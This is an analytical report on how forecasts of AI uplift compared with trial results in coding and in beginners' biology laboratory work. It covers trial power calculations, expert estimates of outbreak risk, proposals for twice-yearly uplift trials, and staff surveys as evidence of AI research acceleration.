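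The two uplift trials are strong evidence against outdated knowledge as the main cause. Some of the machine-learning researchers in Becker and colleagues' study worked at leading AI companies, so they presumably knew the models well. METR had also told all the experts which tools the developers would use. The experts still overestimated the speedup. If they had been thinking of older, weaker models, they should have predicted less help from AI and been closer to the result.

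### Surprising comparisons are likelier to be published

A trial that finds what everyone expected is less interesting to write about. If researchers and journalists mostly pass over such trials, the well-known comparisons will show larger errors than complete sets of forecasts do.

Epoch AI reported on every question in its survey, and its forecasts were much better than the famous cases would suggest. But the Forecasting Research Institute also covered every tournament question with a known answer, and the forecasts of AI test scores were still far off. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found overestimates when they included every project on their platform, so selective publication can't be the whole explanation.

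Selective attention to surprising results also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. Suppose researchers run 20 trials with forecasts, and five show large overestimates, five show large underestimates and ten come out about as predicted. If only the surprises get attention, readers will think forecasters are nearly always badly wrong, but they will see as many overestimates as underestimates. They would see more overestimates only if disappointing results got more attention than pleasant ones. That is possible, since a tool that slows experts down makes a better headline than one that speeds them up slightly more than expected.

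METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected their forecasts before the results of the two trials were known, so they couldn't have chosen these trials because the forecasts had failed. Jabarian and Henkel surveyed recruiters after the experiment, and they mention in their abstract that the result contradicted the recruiters' forecasts. No list exists of all AI trials with recorded forecasts, so the number of unsurprising results missing here is unknown.

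### People underrate models but overrate what users get from them

A forecaster may underestimate what a model can do and also overlook how much of that ability people fail to use. These errors push a forecast of uplift in opposite directions, so the forecast will be too high if the second error is larger. To test this, researchers could ask the same people to predict how well a model will do alone and how well beginners will do with it on the same problems. If this explanation is right, the first forecast will be too low and the second too high, a combination that none of the other explanations predicts.

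Nobody seems to have run that test. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest with its two biology surveys, which it gave to similar kinds of people within a year. Parry and colleagues contrast the laboratory forecasts with benchmark scores, which have risen faster than predicted. But the surveys covered different tasks, and respondents predicted a date in one and success rates in the other.

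In a review of their own scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the length of software tasks AI can handle had grown at almost exactly the pace of one of their main projections. But they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. They also overestimated how well the models would do on SWE-bench Verified.

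The beginner study supports the idea that users leave a lot of a model's ability unused. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners who could consult several models. In the laboratory, beginners also had to carry out the advice by hand. In both cases, a forecast of users' results based on the model's own score would have been too high. But on the computer tasks, beginners with AI still did about four times as well as those without it, so the gain can be large even when much of a model's ability goes unused.

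By contrast, forecasts of AI's use in the wider economy seem to have been too low. AI revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice what the median respondent in Epoch AI's survey had predicted. Todd reports that most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, while the actual figure was 5.7%. It may seem odd that people use and pay for AI more than forecasters expect if they also get less from it.

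In the coding trial, AI slowed the developers down, but most of them kept using Cursor afterward. Customers may likewise pay for AI because it makes work easier or because they believe it saves time, and revenue doesn't show whether they are right. It is also possible that most customers use AI for work that suits it better than maintaining a large, old codebase.

The median respondent to Epoch AI's survey also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. A model can reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI would help non-experts. The rating change is weak evidence for that, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, and because a company's rating is a judgment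 about risk, not a measurement of what beginners achieve.

The explanation probably needs to be narrower. Forecasters seem to overrate AI when the result depends on a user who has to do difficult physical work or who already knows the job very well. They may underrate it when the model does most of the work, as in a written test or a job interview. The Copilot experiment fits this explanation, since a model can write a small web server almost alone. If the narrower explanation is right, forecasters would have guessed too low in the study of beginners at a computer, but no forecast is on record, so that study can't confirm it.

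## What recorded predictions are used for in trial design and risk assessment

Before recruiting anyone for the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had to predict how much AI would help, because the number of people a trial needs depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. They expected a larger effect than the median forecaster later did, and the trial turned out to be too small to determine whether AI doubles a beginner's odds of success.

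### How an optimistic forecast makes a trial too small

Hong and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if AI helped as much as they expected. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. To work out how many people they needed, they used pilot tests to estimate the success rates for each core task:

| | Without AI, planned | Without AI, measured | With AI, planned | With AI, measured |
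|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The estimates for cloning and virus production were far too high. The estimate for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, although Hong and colleagues write that beginners did much better at it than they had anticipated. They expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the trial found the reverse. That could be chance, since none of the differences between the groups was significant.

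For a trial like this one, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.645 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 1.282 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²,

where a and b are the expected success rates without and with AI, and m is their average. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.282 sets the power at 90%. With rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the top of the fraction is about 3.48 and the bottom is 0.216², or about 0.047, so each group needs about 75 people. Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 in total, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

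The formula divides by the square of the expected difference, so halving that difference can require up to four times as many people. Less optimistic predictions would have led to a much larger trial:

| Prediction | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | about 120 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 8% | 16% | about 280 |
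| Measured rate without AI, odds doubled by AI | 6.6% | 12.3% | about 440 |

The last row uses an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Without AI, 5 people succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds were 5/71, or about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.14, which is a success rate of 0.14/1.14, or about 12.3%. An odds ratio of 3 would give a success rate of about 17.4%.

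Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming an odds ratio of about 2.9, but fewer beginners succeeded without AI than they had expected. At that lower success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. So even if AI had helped about as much as they expected, overestimating the beginners' success rate would have cut the power from 90% to roughly 73%. For this reason, forecasts of how the control group will do without AI matter as well as forecasts of AI's effect.

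Low power makes a finding of no effect less informative. Suppose someone thinks before the trial that AI is equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. With 36% power, the trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and it would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if AI did nothing. After a result that isn't significant, the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or 40%. With 90% power, it would have fallen to about 10%. The actual counts, in which the AI group was slightly behind, are stronger evidence than the lack of significance alone, but they lower the probability only to about 30%.

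Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, when the trial was almost over, so the forecasts came too late to help plan it. Even a trial sized using the median forecast would have had about a quarter of the people needed to detect a doubling reliably. The superforecasters' numbers would have been a better basis for planning, but nobody could have known that in advance.

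Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give more people time to finish. A small pilot can easily mislead. If the true success rate is 6.6%, about half of all ten-person pilots will have no successes, but so will about one in eight if the true rate is 18.8%.

Researchers can also choose an outcome that more people reach. Active Site points out that success rates for single tasks and steps were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect. The drawback is that completing one step, such as keeping cells alive, isn't enough to make a virus.

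### How the laboratory result changed estimates of outbreak risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

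This change is small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people whose forecasts had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, so using only the best forecasters would not have changed the result much either.

It isn't clear how much of the change was due to the trial. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and three months of other news had passed. To separate the trial's effect from these influences, Parry and colleagues would have needed a second group that answered again without seeing the result.

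The forecasters lowered their estimates of what beginners could do by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. The small change in the risk estimates may still be right, because laboratory accidents and trained biologists can also cause outbreaks, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about either. Some of the nine who raised their estimates may have expected even fewer beginners to succeed than actually did.

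Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, and to estimate the risk for different results:

| Imagined result of the repeat | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% succeed with AI | 0.3% |
| 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed with AI | 1.3% |

The estimated risk only about doubles when five times as many beginners succeed, which makes sense if beginners with AI are one of several sources of risk.

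A government could use these answers to agree in advance on what it would do if a repeat found 25%.

### An estimate whose condition has come true

Williams and colleagues asked a similar question in their earlier survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When the experts supposed that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in early 2026, their median estimate for 2028 rose to 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 had already done this by April 2025.

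If an expert's estimates are consistent, the overall risk is an average of the risk if the condition comes true and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each is:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the probability of the condition and r is the risk without it. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. An expert who thought p was 5% would have put r at about 0.24%. Once the condition comes true, p is 1 and the expert should move to 1.5%, unless something else has changed.

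People don't seem to have made that change. Parry and colleagues collected their first forecasts after o3's release and before the laboratory result, and the median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' estimate before o3. The two groups of respondents were different, and some in the later group may not have heard about o3's score. But both groups had a similar mix of people, and the later question covered slightly more outbreaks because it also counted those that caused $1 trillion in damage.

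One reason to doubt the 1.5% is that the experts didn't know the best team's score, so they may have imagined a much better model than o3. Most respondents also didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, so to imagine a match in early 2026, as the condition required, they had to picture AI improving far faster than they believed it would. If they had mostly overestimated the virologists, the actual match is less alarming than what they imagined.

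The experts' other answers suggest that the estimates are rough. Their median risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, compared with 1.5% for a high score on a written test. With 46 experts, that difference could be chance, but the first figure should be much higher than the second because making the virus is a far more direct danger. The experts may have read every condition as "AI has become much more capable" and raised their estimates by about the same amount.

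An estimate based on the VCT alone is also out of date. The laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to beginners, which would lower the estimate, and newer models have scored higher than o3, which would raise it.

Outcomes will not soon settle whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5% or 0.3%, because at either rate most years would pass without one. Even 50 years without an epidemic would only cut the odds in favor of the higher figure by about half.

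The experts' comparisons between scenarios may be more useful than their estimates of absolute risk. They thought that if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, two measures together would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI companies would have to stop users from bypassing their models' safeguards, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Even if both estimates were several times too high, the measures could still remove about two thirds of the risk. Nobody has tested that proportion either, but it depends less on knowing how often epidemics occur.

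The survey also supports tying a safeguard to an event rather than a forecast date. A rule that took effect when AI matched the virologists would have applied from April 2025, while a plan based on the median forecast would not have taken effect until after 2030. A rule tied to an event works only if someone checks whether the event has happened, as Williams and colleagues did here.

### Predictions for a repeat of the trial

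Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, but nobody seems to have published a repeat by early December 2026. The median forecasts of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030 are therefore still untested. The middle half of the 2030 forecasts runs from 8% to 15%. The most similar later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large benefit, but its participants worked at a computer.

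The 7% may be too low, because the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models make fewer of the mistakes that mattered. Most of the forecasters had also just learned that their predictions were much too high, and may have overcorrected.

A repeat of the same size couldn't confirm the forecasters' expectations, because distinguishing 11% with AI from 6.6% without it would take about 700 people in each group. Distinguishing 25% from 5% takes only about 55 per group, so a repeat with 150 people would almost certainly detect the result that forecasters said would double the risk. That may be enough for a decision about safeguards, because the trial only needs to detect help large enough to change what governments or companies do.

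### Regular trials between model releases

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, proposes in METR's essay that researchers run such trials about every six months. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. They would still test every model with benchmarks, and the trials would show what the scores mean for real users.

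Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a model runs on the company's own servers and a trial finds a danger after release, the company can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The company can't tighten them once people have downloaded the model. The argument also fails if the possible harm in those months is too great.

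The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, $2.9 million. Staffing is the greater obstacle, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many models the researchers test, so testing several at once lowers the cost per model.

The conditional forecasts give a rough idea of whether a trial is worth its cost. Finding 25% success with AI would raise the estimated risk by 0.4 percentage points, which adds $4 billion of expected damage in 2028 for an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial has a 5% chance of finding this, the average is $200 million, and the trial would pay for itself if the safeguards it led to prevented 1% of that damage. This leaves out the cost of the safeguards and relies on risk estimates that may be far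 off. However, those estimates would have to be about a hundred times too high before a trial that led to effective safeguards looked like a waste of money.

Righetti also considers recorded predictions a useful reference point for policymakers who have to interpret a trial's results.

Even with a trial every six months, published results would lag behind current models. The laboratory trial took nearly eight months from start to publication. At that speed, just before each new result came out, the latest published trial would have tested models from about 14 months earlier. Righetti thinks experienced teams could work faster.

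### Staff surveys as a substitute for trials

AI companies also need to know how much AI speeds up their own research, because progress could become too fast for their safety work to keep up. Trials that measure this are becoming harder to run. So many programmers refused to work without AI that Becker and colleagues judged their second coding trial unreliable, and paying people to work without AI costs more as AI becomes more useful.

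In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR notes in its review.

METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, METR objected to the framing and level of detail of the questions, and its own research had found that people answer similar questions inaccurately. For example, developers in its first coding trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

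If Anthropic's employees overrate AI in the same way, their answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and the company's conclusion would be more secure than it seems. But judging whether a model could replace a colleague is different from judging one's own speed, and employees might underrate the model there, especially if they think mostly of the parts of the job it does badly.

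METR still wants companies to use surveys, which are cheap and can cover work that no trial could. METR (2026) recommends asking people how much more valuable their work is with AI, since answers about speed tend to be higher. It also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, because they are closer to those who decide whether the tools are worth paying for. This second recommendation is harder to accept because, in the coding trial, predictions by economists and machine-learning researchers were further from the result than the developers' own, although managers at least see their teams' work.

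A company can also combine several kinds of evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that they tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration.

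That is better evidence than 16 opinions, but it has no control group. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The researchers saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If they had also recorded a number for that year, a second assessment could check it.

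### Deciding before a trial is finished

A company that must decide about a release next week usually has to choose between a forecast and an unwritten guess. A forecast is better because other people can examine it and later compare it with a result. If forecasters predicted each of Righetti's twice-yearly trials, their forecasts could be checked against five more results in about two and a half years, which might be enough to reveal a consistent bias.

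Forecasters who have accurately predicted how much AI helps beginners might still do no better than anyone else on questions that no trial can check, such as how much AI helps teams of experts design weapons.

Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, since recent filters for dangerous questions probably took months to develop. A company that aims to have its safeguards ready by the median forecast date for the danger's arrival will be late about half the time, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. If being late could do serious harm, the company should plan for the date by which forecasters see a 10% or even 5% chance that the danger will have arrived.
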